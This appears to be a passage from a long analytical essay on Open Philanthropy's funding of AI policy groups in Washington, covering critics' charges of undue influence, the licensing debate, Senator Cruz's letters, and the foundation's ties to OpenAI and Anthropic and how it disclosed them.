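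The order does support Raji's argument in one respect. The main new duties it placed directly on AI developers were the reporting requirements for very large models and computing clusters, while its provisions on present harms mostly directed agencies to write guidance and reports. This difference may reflect the president's legal powers more than anyone's influence. Biden based the reporting requirements on the Defense Production Act, a national security law that gave him no comparable power over biased hiring software.

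Congress did little about either kind of risk. The Senate forums on AI, one of which Raji attended, ended in a May 2024 report. According to Thierer, it contained no general licensing system, left the details to committees and proposed about $30 billion in spending. He counted 111 AI bills pending in Congress, some on elections or jobs. Arnold and Toner wrote that most such bills had stalled. When Congress did pass a law on an AI harm, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, it addressed a present harm, the publication of intimate images without consent, including AI-generated images.

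Venkatasubramanian's fear that Congress would use its one chance on catastrophic risk therefore did not come true. Bills on present harms might still have gone further without competition from catastrophic risk, but the more obvious obstacle was industry. According to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, lawmakers and lobbyists cited the lack of legislation as proof that the corporate campaign had worked. The number of organisations lobbying on AI almost tripled in 2023, to 460, and Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counted 2,136 lobbyists working on AI that year.

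Open Philanthropy's funding was, however, comparable in size to the largest technology companies' spending on lobbying. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reported that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, on all subjects. In the year to June 2023, Good Ventures paid CSET, RAND, Horizon and CNAS about $59 million. The comparison is rough, because the grants paid for research and fellowships, some lasting several years, and companies also have ways to gain influence that lobbying figures do not cover.

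### Would licensing protect OpenAI and Anthropic?

Raji also objected that few companies could cope with a licensing regime, so licensing would entrench the leaders, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had financial and personal ties to Open Philanthropy.

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had made a similar argument about campaigners against AI risk in general. As SiliconANGLE (2023) reported, he divided the supporters of such movements into "Baptists", who sincerely want reform, and "Bootleggers", who make money from the resulting rules. He wrote that the Bootleggers usually win and get protection from competition. On this view, a sincere funder can still help large companies, for example by supporting a licensing law that shelters OpenAI. That weakens one of the replies from Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, who called it "misguided" to think that the foundation,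 its funders or its grantees had financial motives.

The economic argument is about fixed costs. A licence takes lawyers, security staff, safety tests and paperwork, and much of this costs about the same for any company, but a large one can spread the expense over more sales. Levine replied that rules for frontier models would burden "companies that already have vast resources", and so give an advantage to start-ups and independent researchers, whose less dangerous models would be exempt.

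Suppose a licence costs any company $20 million a year, and lawmakers can exempt companies whose models all cost less than $100 million to train. The figures in this example are invented.

| Developer | Yearly spending on models | Licence cost with no exemption | Licence cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | $2 billion | $20 million (1%) | $20 million (1%) |
| Challenger training a $150 million model | $200 million | $20 million (10%) | $20 million (10%) |
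| Small developer | $10 million | $20 million (200%) | Nothing |

Raji is right if there is no exemption, because the licence costs the small developer twice its budget. An exemption would make Levine right about the small developer, which would then have a slight advantage over the large company. But it wouldn't help the challenger, which would still pay ten times as much as the large company in proportion to its spending. It would also create a sudden jump in costs at the threshold. A developer that moves from a $99 million model to a $101 million one would pay $2 million more for training and $20 million for the licence.

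A high licensing threshold helps competition if cheap models can win customers from the most capable ones. But if customers mainly want the most capable model, licensing protects the companies that already make one, which included OpenAI and Anthropic. Costs that rise with the number or size of a company's models are easier on newcomers, while a threshold set at a fixed amount of computation covers more companies as chips get cheaper. Levine also left out start-ups that build on models other companies release openly. If licensing stopped Meta from releasing a model, those start-ups would suffer even though they needed no licence themselves.

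His defence fits Muehlhauser's 2023 list of policy ideas, which limited licences to frontier models and large computing clusters, and Biden's order, which required only reports. But it does not fit a draft federal bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. According to Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, the bill would have required permits for a wide range of software and made open-source projects verify the identity of every user.

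The companies did not agree on licensing either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to adopt it. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Clark accepted Raji's economic argument, but his opposition makes it harder to argue that supporters of licensing were acting on Anthropic's behalf. Thierer accused OpenAI of using regulation against its competitors, but he also thought more companies were turning against licensing as they worked out what compliance would cost. Congress never passed a licensing law, so nobody has been able to observe who would have gained from one.

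### Free-market critics of the network

Weiss-Blatt's essay claimed that in 2023 the effective altruist campaign "took over the AI industry, AI media coverage, and AI regulation". Her best evidence concerns the media. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised the widely reported statement of May 2023 that compared the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and she calculated that over 90 percent of its money came from Open Philanthropy. This shows that the foundation funded a group that helped set the public agenda, but not that the money changed what the signatories believed. Her claim about regulation is too strong, since Congress passed no AI licensing law that year.

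In a later Techdirt essay, *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, Weiss-Blatt argued that the movement had used global poverty to recruit people for work on AI risk. She quoted many members' posts. In 2015, for example, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, wrote that neither extinction risk nor Open Philanthropy could be the movement's public face. The posts are good evidence that some members wanted to keep quiet about AI, but poor evidence against the foundation, which made AI safety a priority area in 2016, as Weiss-Blatt noted, and published its reasons for backing CSET. She also described the poverty work as a mirage, although Good Ventures was still funding malnutrition treatment in Africa while it paid the Washington groups.

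The magazine Reason objected to the laws that groups in the network wanted. The Center for AI Policy's draft would have let the head of a new agency shut down the frontier AI industry for six months and, in an emergency declared by the president, seize hardware. Reason also attacked SB 1047, a California bill sponsored by the Center for AI Safety, which it said would make developers of expensive models prove in advance that the models could never cause critical damage.

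The link to Open Philanthropy is much clearer for SB 1047. The foundation gave the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million in late 2022, according to Politico, so critics could fairly say one of its grantees was promoting binding law as well as research. For the Center for AI Policy, the article cited general ties to effective altruist and longtermist funding but named no grant from the foundation. Neither proposal became law. The federal draft had no sponsor in Congress when Reason wrote about it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024.

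The charge reached the White House in 2025, when David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Sacks relied on Weiss-Blatt's research, which by then put the donors' spending at more than $1 billion. He also cited polls in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 percent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for that gap to show what the donations did. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. If he is right, a campaign about extinction did not create most of the distrust. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage the risks of AI and realise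 its benefits.

### Senator Cruz's letters

Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024, sent three sets of letters about outside influence on AI policy. Democrats held the majority that year, so he could request documents but not compel anyone to produce them.

| Date | Recipient | What he asked for | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2024 | Commerce and Transportation Departments, Federal Trade Commission, National Science Foundation | Information on temporary staff from outside bodies and on employees doing AI work | 15 July |
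| 13 September 2024 | RAND | Its role in the executive order, the staff involved, their outside pay, and federal money for work on AI or misinformation | 27 September |
| 21 November 2024 | Justice Department | Records on whether the Centre for the Governance of AI had registered as a foreign agent | 12 December |

Cruz began his July letters with the White House's announcement that agencies had met all the order's deadlines up to April while hiring only 150 people for AI roles. To explain this, he suggested in the letter to the Commerce Department, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), that outsiders on temporary IPA assignments had done the work. But he also listed more ordinary explanations, such as giving existing employees extra duties or pausing other projects, and he offered no evidence against them.

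He had a better case on transparency. Agencies do not have to report IPA assignments to the government's central personnel office. Axios' *Scoop* noted that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, saw advantages in the scheme but found in 2022 that the personnel office did not know how often agencies used it. Cruz's staff had already questioned the Commerce Department and received no response.

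Cruz and Venkatasubramanian both compared Open Philanthropy to Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who had helped pay for staff in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, partly through IPA assignments. Venkatasubramanian called it "the same playbook". The two cases are alike in that a private donor helped decide which experts government offices could afford. But the comparison also shows that the practice was not limited to people worried about extinction. The office Schmidt helped to staff published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Venkatasubramanian co-wrote and which deals with present harms. It would be wrong to infer from this that the Blueprint was Schmidt's policy, and the same caution should apply to officials with a link to Open Philanthropy.

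Cruz was less cautious. Citing a *New York Post* article, he wrote that Moskovitz was paying "his fellows" at the National Security Council and the Defense and Commerce Departments, and concluded that "large AI technology companies" were shaping policy from the inside. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* repeated that claim. Horizon did use Open Philanthropy's money to place fellows in federal agencies. But Moskovitz's company, Asana, sells work-management software, and Cruz gave no evidence that an AI developer had paid or directed any of the fellows.

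Cruz made the same leap in his September letter to Matheny at RAND, where he called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. That is false. Moskovitz and Tuna financed the foundation, and the documented grant, $30 million in 2017, went from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI. Cruz cited a February 2024 Politico article by Brendan Bordelon about lobbying by AI safety groups with billionaire backers, but having billionaire backers does not make a foundation part of a company, even if they have invested in it.

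Other details in the letter, released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), hold up better. Cruz said RAND had received $16 million for work on AI risk, which matches the total of two gifts from 2023. He also pointed out that Matheny, RAND's head, sat on the board of Horizon, which placed fellows at RAND. A senator can reasonably ask about both, whatever RAND contributed to the order.

Cruz's larger theory was that the order would protect established AI companies and let the government control speech. Andreessen would have good reason to complain if the order shut out new companies, because his firm invests in start-ups. Yet in a16z's *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024), he called the order's direct commands "quite benign" and objected mainly that some fifteen agencies could now claim authority over AI. As for speech, RAND had done research on disinformation for the Department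 of Homeland Security, and one of its papers suggested rules for content moderation. Section 4 of the order covers labelling AI-generated content but has no rule about which opinions people may post. Cruz also attacked RAND for its attention to misinformation, one of the present harms that Raji feared Congress would neglect.

Cruz's November letter concerned a British nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* does not mention Open Philanthropy. Cruz argued that the Centre should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which covers people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal. He pointed out that its leaders were based in Britain, that its American branch had only a "virtual office", and that its staff had lobbied policymakers and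 spoken at a Senate forum. These facts could justify asking whether the American branch was acting for its British parent, but neither they nor the Centre's research collaboration with Britain's AI Safety Institute shows that the British government directed the Centre. In FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*, the Centre said it was "strictly independent" and would cooperate with the authorities if required.

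## What ties to AI companies did Open Philanthropy have, and what did it disclose?

Open Philanthropy's main donor and senior staff had close ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, but only some of those ties gave anyone a financial interest. Senator Cruz was wrong to call the organization the charitable arm of the two companies.

| Tie | Dates | Kind of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman's investment in Asana | 2016 | Financial, but in Moskovitz's company |
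| Grant to OpenAI, with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky | Grant in 2017, seat until 2021 | No shares; a say in OpenAI's governance |
| Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic | From 2021 | Financial |
| Luke Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board | Until May 2024 | No reported financial interest; a director's legal duties |
| Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president | Engaged by March 2017 | Family, and financial through her shares |
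| Karnofsky's job at Anthropic | From January 2025 | Employment |
| Jason Matheny's place on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | September to December 2023 | Neither financial nor family |

### OpenAI

OpenAI was a non-profit when it approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. The foundation proposed a larger grant of $30 million in general support over three years, along with a seat on OpenAI's board for Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director. He would visit about once a week and oversee safety and governance work with one other board member. On its page about the grant, Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for it depended on this partnership. The foundation was openly paying for influence over OpenAI, while its later critics suspected that AI companies were gaining influence through it. But the foundation also hoped that leading AI companies would help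 shape policy discussions if transformative AI seemed near.

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that the foundation's spokesman, Mike Levine, described the money as funding for safety work and denied that it had bought a stake in OpenAI. He was right that the foundation got no shares, and safety was its motive, but the grant was general support, which pays for whatever the recipient does. The foundation noted on its own page that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art.

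The page ends by disclosing that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Daniela later worked at OpenAI and kept equity in it, which gave Karnofsky an indirect financial interest in the company.

Politico reported that Altman led a $50 million venture capital investment in Asana in 2016, and that Asana and OpenAI later shared a board member, Adam D'Angelo. The investment gave Altman a reason to want Asana to succeed, but it did not give Moskovitz or the foundation a stake in OpenAI. OpenAI declined to comment on its ties to the foundation, and Asana did not respond.

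### Anthropic

Moskovitz's own investment in Anthropic is the clearest financial tie. In May 2021, the company announced a $124 million funding round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, with Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the other investors (Anthropic, 2021). The announcement does not list individual amounts, so it is hard to check the Washington Examiner's description of Moskovitz as a major investor in the round.

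In 2023 Moskovitz told Politico that any returns "will be entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work", and that he had invested for the same reason he funded non-profits, to make transformative AI safer. In 2025 he and Tuna reportedly moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle that would reinvest the returns (Coacci, 2025, *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*). The Examiner reported that they did this to avoid the appearance of conflicts of interest. Neither article names the vehicle or cites a filing, so it is unclear who controls the shares and what the proceeds can pay for.

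If the reports are right, Moskovitz can no longer profit personally from that stake. But a charity that owns Anthropic shares has more to give away when the company does well. A 10 percent rise in a $500 million stake would add $50 million, nearly as much as Good Ventures paid the Washington groups in the year to June 2023. The pledge and the transfer are therefore a much better answer to the charge of private profit than to the charge that the philanthropy had a stake in Anthropic's success.

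Muehlhauser had a different conflict. In October 2023 he was both Open Philanthropy's head of AI governance grants and one of Anthropic's four directors. Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. But directors are legally accountable to stockholders, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains, though Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation lets them weigh the public interest too. Muehlhauser therefore owed duties to a company while he funded groups advising Congress on how to regulate it. He gave up the seat in May 2024 to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*.

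Karnofsky was the most candid about his position. His wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic and was its president. In *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy to work on AI safety*, Karnofsky (2023) disclosed that 80 percent of her Anthropic equity was pledged to charity, though the pledge was not legally binding, and that none of her OpenAI equity was pledged. He said he often opened meetings by mentioning the conflict.

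In spring 2024 Karnofsky left the foundation's staff for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, but stayed on the foundation's board for the time being. He explained in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he was no longer much involved in grantmaking, and that the foundation would benefit from less ambiguity about his role, given his marriage. One reader objected that the conflict was more alarming in someone trying to influence national policy, because he stood to lose a lot of money if governments paused AI development. Karnofsky replied on 13 May that his wife did not plan to sell all her shares, partly because they carried important voting rights. He accepted that he had "a significant conflict of interest that isn't going away". He also said that he would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that the policies he favoured would,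 if anything, make the shares less valuable.

Anthropic hired Holden Karnofsky in January 2025. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, reported that he was working on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its protocols for managing the risks of powerful models. The job came too late to have influenced the grants that critics attacked in 2023, but he was already married to Amodei when Open Philanthropy made them.

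Matheny's conflict was brief but badly timed, because he was still a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in October 2023, when President Biden signed the executive order to which RAND researchers had contributed. Anthropic set up the Trust with five members who had no financial stake in the company, and gave it the power to choose a growing share of the board, reaching a majority within four years. RAND's spokesman told Politico that RAND had reviewed the appointment for conflicts and that Matheny was a "financially disinterested trustee". Anthropic said in a notice, reproduced in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, that he stepped down that December to preempt potential conflicts with RAND's policy work, a reason that would also have applied in September.

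Within about eight months of Politico's investigation, Matheny had left the Trust, Karnofsky had left Open Philanthropy's staff and Muehlhauser had left Anthropic's board. The press coverage was not among the stated reasons, though it may have made these overlaps harder to defend. The wider connections continued, and Anthropic later announced that Richard Fontaine, the head of CNAS, had joined the Trust. Joe Carlsmith, who had led a research team at the foundation, described his move to the company in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

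### What outsiders could learn

Critics learned much of what they knew about the grants from the foundation itself. Its public database lists recipients, amounts and purposes, and includes Matheny's discretion over gifts to RAND. On the OpenAI page, the foundation gave much more detail, explaining its reasons, its disagreements with OpenAI and the personal relationships involved. It also disclosed that OpenAI staff had reviewed the text before publication.

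That page became an exception in August 2017, five months after the grant, when the foundation generally stopped publishing staff members' relationships with grantees and removed most of its earlier disclosures. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* gives the privacy of staff and grantees as one reason. The foundation kept a few disclosures that others had already discussed publicly or that readers needed to understand a grant. A 2023 grant could therefore have involved a similar relationship without the foundation disclosing it.

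The foundation handles conflicts internally instead. Coefficient Giving requires grant investigators to update a list of possible conflicts at least once a year. Its lawyers can then recommend telling the other approvers, bringing in an independent reviewer or taking the investigator off the grant. Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* also has a section on personal investments. These safeguards are sensible, but the public normally cannot see whether anyone applied them. A reader of the database could not tell, for example, whether Muehlhauser had stepped aside from any grant while he was an Anthropic director.

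The foundation was less open about Horizon. Levine declined to say how much it had spent on fellows. Even if the cost of extending particular fellowships was still uncertain, he could have disclosed the $11.8 million that Good Ventures had already paid the institute. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, did not answer when Politico asked what share of its current funding came from Open Philanthropy.

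Money from the other donors Open Philanthropy advised is even harder to trace, because their payments do not appear in Good Ventures' tax return. Someone who looked only at Good Ventures' money could therefore underestimate how much funding Open Philanthropy helped arrange.

### Muehlhauser's statement and the replies

Muehlhauser gave the fullest account of those other donors a year after the Politico investigation. He posted it under his user name on 14 November in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024) to correct misconceptions about the foundation's grants on AI and other catastrophic risks. He wrote that the foundation regularly advised more than 20 philanthropists besides Good Ventures on such risks and had helped to move tens of millions of dollars of their money in the past year, though they declined most of its recommendations.

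He added that some organisations might prefer donors without the foundation's connections to AI companies. This is a legitimate reason to seek other funding, and by giving it he conceded that the ties could harm a grantee's reputation. The groups most worried about the association may therefore be the ones whose links to the foundation are hardest to see.

Most of the statement concerned independence. Muehlhauser wrote that his colleagues working on AI spent almost no time advocating specific policies, and that their grantees often disagreed, sometimes backing nearly opposite measures. The foundation had funded people who doubted that AI posed a catastrophic risk. Most of its AI money had gone to research and developing talent, because the staff were still unsure about the risks and the remedies.

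This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the foundation handed out a list of bills to support, but a weaker one to critics of Horizon, because placing fellows in Senate offices is itself a form of talent development.

Muehlhauser also rejected the idea that the foundation served AI companies. He wrote that the companies were "creating enormous risks to humanity", that their precautions were inadequate, and that organisations the foundation had directed money to regularly proposed rules that nearly all the companies opposed. Another user, Michael Dickens, asked for examples of such proposals and of grantees' official criticism of the companies. In January 2025 Muehlhauser posted about thirty links collected by a colleague, nearly all to individuals' posts on X. He soon withdrew two because the journalists who wrote them worked for a publication the foundation had not funded. The list shows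 that staff and grantees felt free to criticise the companies in public, but it provides little evidence of official statements or proposed rules.

The sharpest exchange was about politics. Muehlhauser had called AI policy work with conservative audiences "especially urgent and neglected" and said his team recommended such projects to "several funders". A user named Jason pointed out that Muehlhauser had not named Good Ventures among them. Jason did not object to donors following their own values, but thought people planning careers needed to know if the dominant funder had ruled out their field. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He said the boundaries were fuzzy and might shift. He did not reply when another user asked which kinds he meant.

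Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, thought the original post had misled most of its readers on this point. He argued that Good Ventures had once approved almost everything Open Philanthropy recommended, but that trust between them had partly broken down. If Good Ventures refused a grant, he said, the grant's supporters had to persuade outside donors who rejected most proposals, and this discouraged people from working with the political right. Muehlhauser replied that there were too few good projects. He said that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for right-of-centre work, and that Good Ventures still funded groups that dealt with Republicans, including Horizon.

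They also disagreed about how much the other donors mattered. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, particularly for his own team. Habryka began with one joint project to which other donors gave about $20 million a year. He credited Open Philanthropy with half of that, or $10 million, and compared it with Good Ventures' $600 million a year. He knew of no other joint project that large, but even three would bring the outside share to just under 5 percent ($30 million of $630 million).

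But his estimate covers the whole foundation, including global health, and he acknowledged that the figure for AI governance might be substantially lower than 95 percent, so both men could be right. Neither gave the share of AI policy money that came from other donors, which is the figure that matters most for Washington.

Muehlhauser wrote in December that, in his personal view, most concrete progress on the worst AI risks came from people working "mostly behind-the-scenes for years". One of his examples was chip export controls, on which he had been undecided in 2023. Habryka replied that some of this work had been "conspiratorial and secretive" and had probably backfired, because people could not be honest about their motives. Former congressman David Skaggs had made a similar complaint about Horizon, but Habryka himself feared an AI catastrophe.

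### The 2025 essays

Open Philanthropy (2025) introduced three essays on its AI work in its newsletter of 6 November 2025, the month it became Coefficient Giving. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, and its president, Emily Oehlsen, wrote two about pursuing AI's benefits while limiting its dangers. Berger and a colleague wrote the third, a call for more donors.

In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen repeated Muehlhauser's claim that grantees disagree and gave better evidence for it. One grantee found that language models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens. Another, RAND, found that current models did not substantially raise the risk of a biological attack. The studies looked at somewhat different conditions, but RAND's finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that the foundation paid for alarming results.

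The essay also comes closer than Muehlhauser's statement to endorsing particular laws. Its list of valuable work includes proposals, such as California's SB 53 and a bipartisan federal bill, to make large developers adopt safety and security practices. The foundation had funded only some of the work on the list. The essay calls for AI safety to remain a bipartisan cause but does not mention the limits Good Ventures had placed on right-of-centre advocacy.

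On present harms, Berger and Oehlsen partly confirmed Deborah Raji's fears. They wrote that proposed regulation aimed at "smaller-scale harms" often seemed overly restrictive to them, and that they were typically sceptical of rules that would not reduce the worst risks. This shows that the foundation's leaders had a preference about which AI laws were worth passing, though it does not prove that the foundation drew Congress's attention away from bias or privacy.

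They mentioned Anthropic several times, once for developing the kind of safety policy they valued, but did not mention Moskovitz's investment in it or Karnofsky's marriage and new job. Those ties may soon matter more. In September 2026, Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* described the foundation as a favourite of Anthropic executives and a likely channel for the fortunes that stock market listings would create. The foundation would then advise donors whose wealth came from a company its grantees want the government to regulate.
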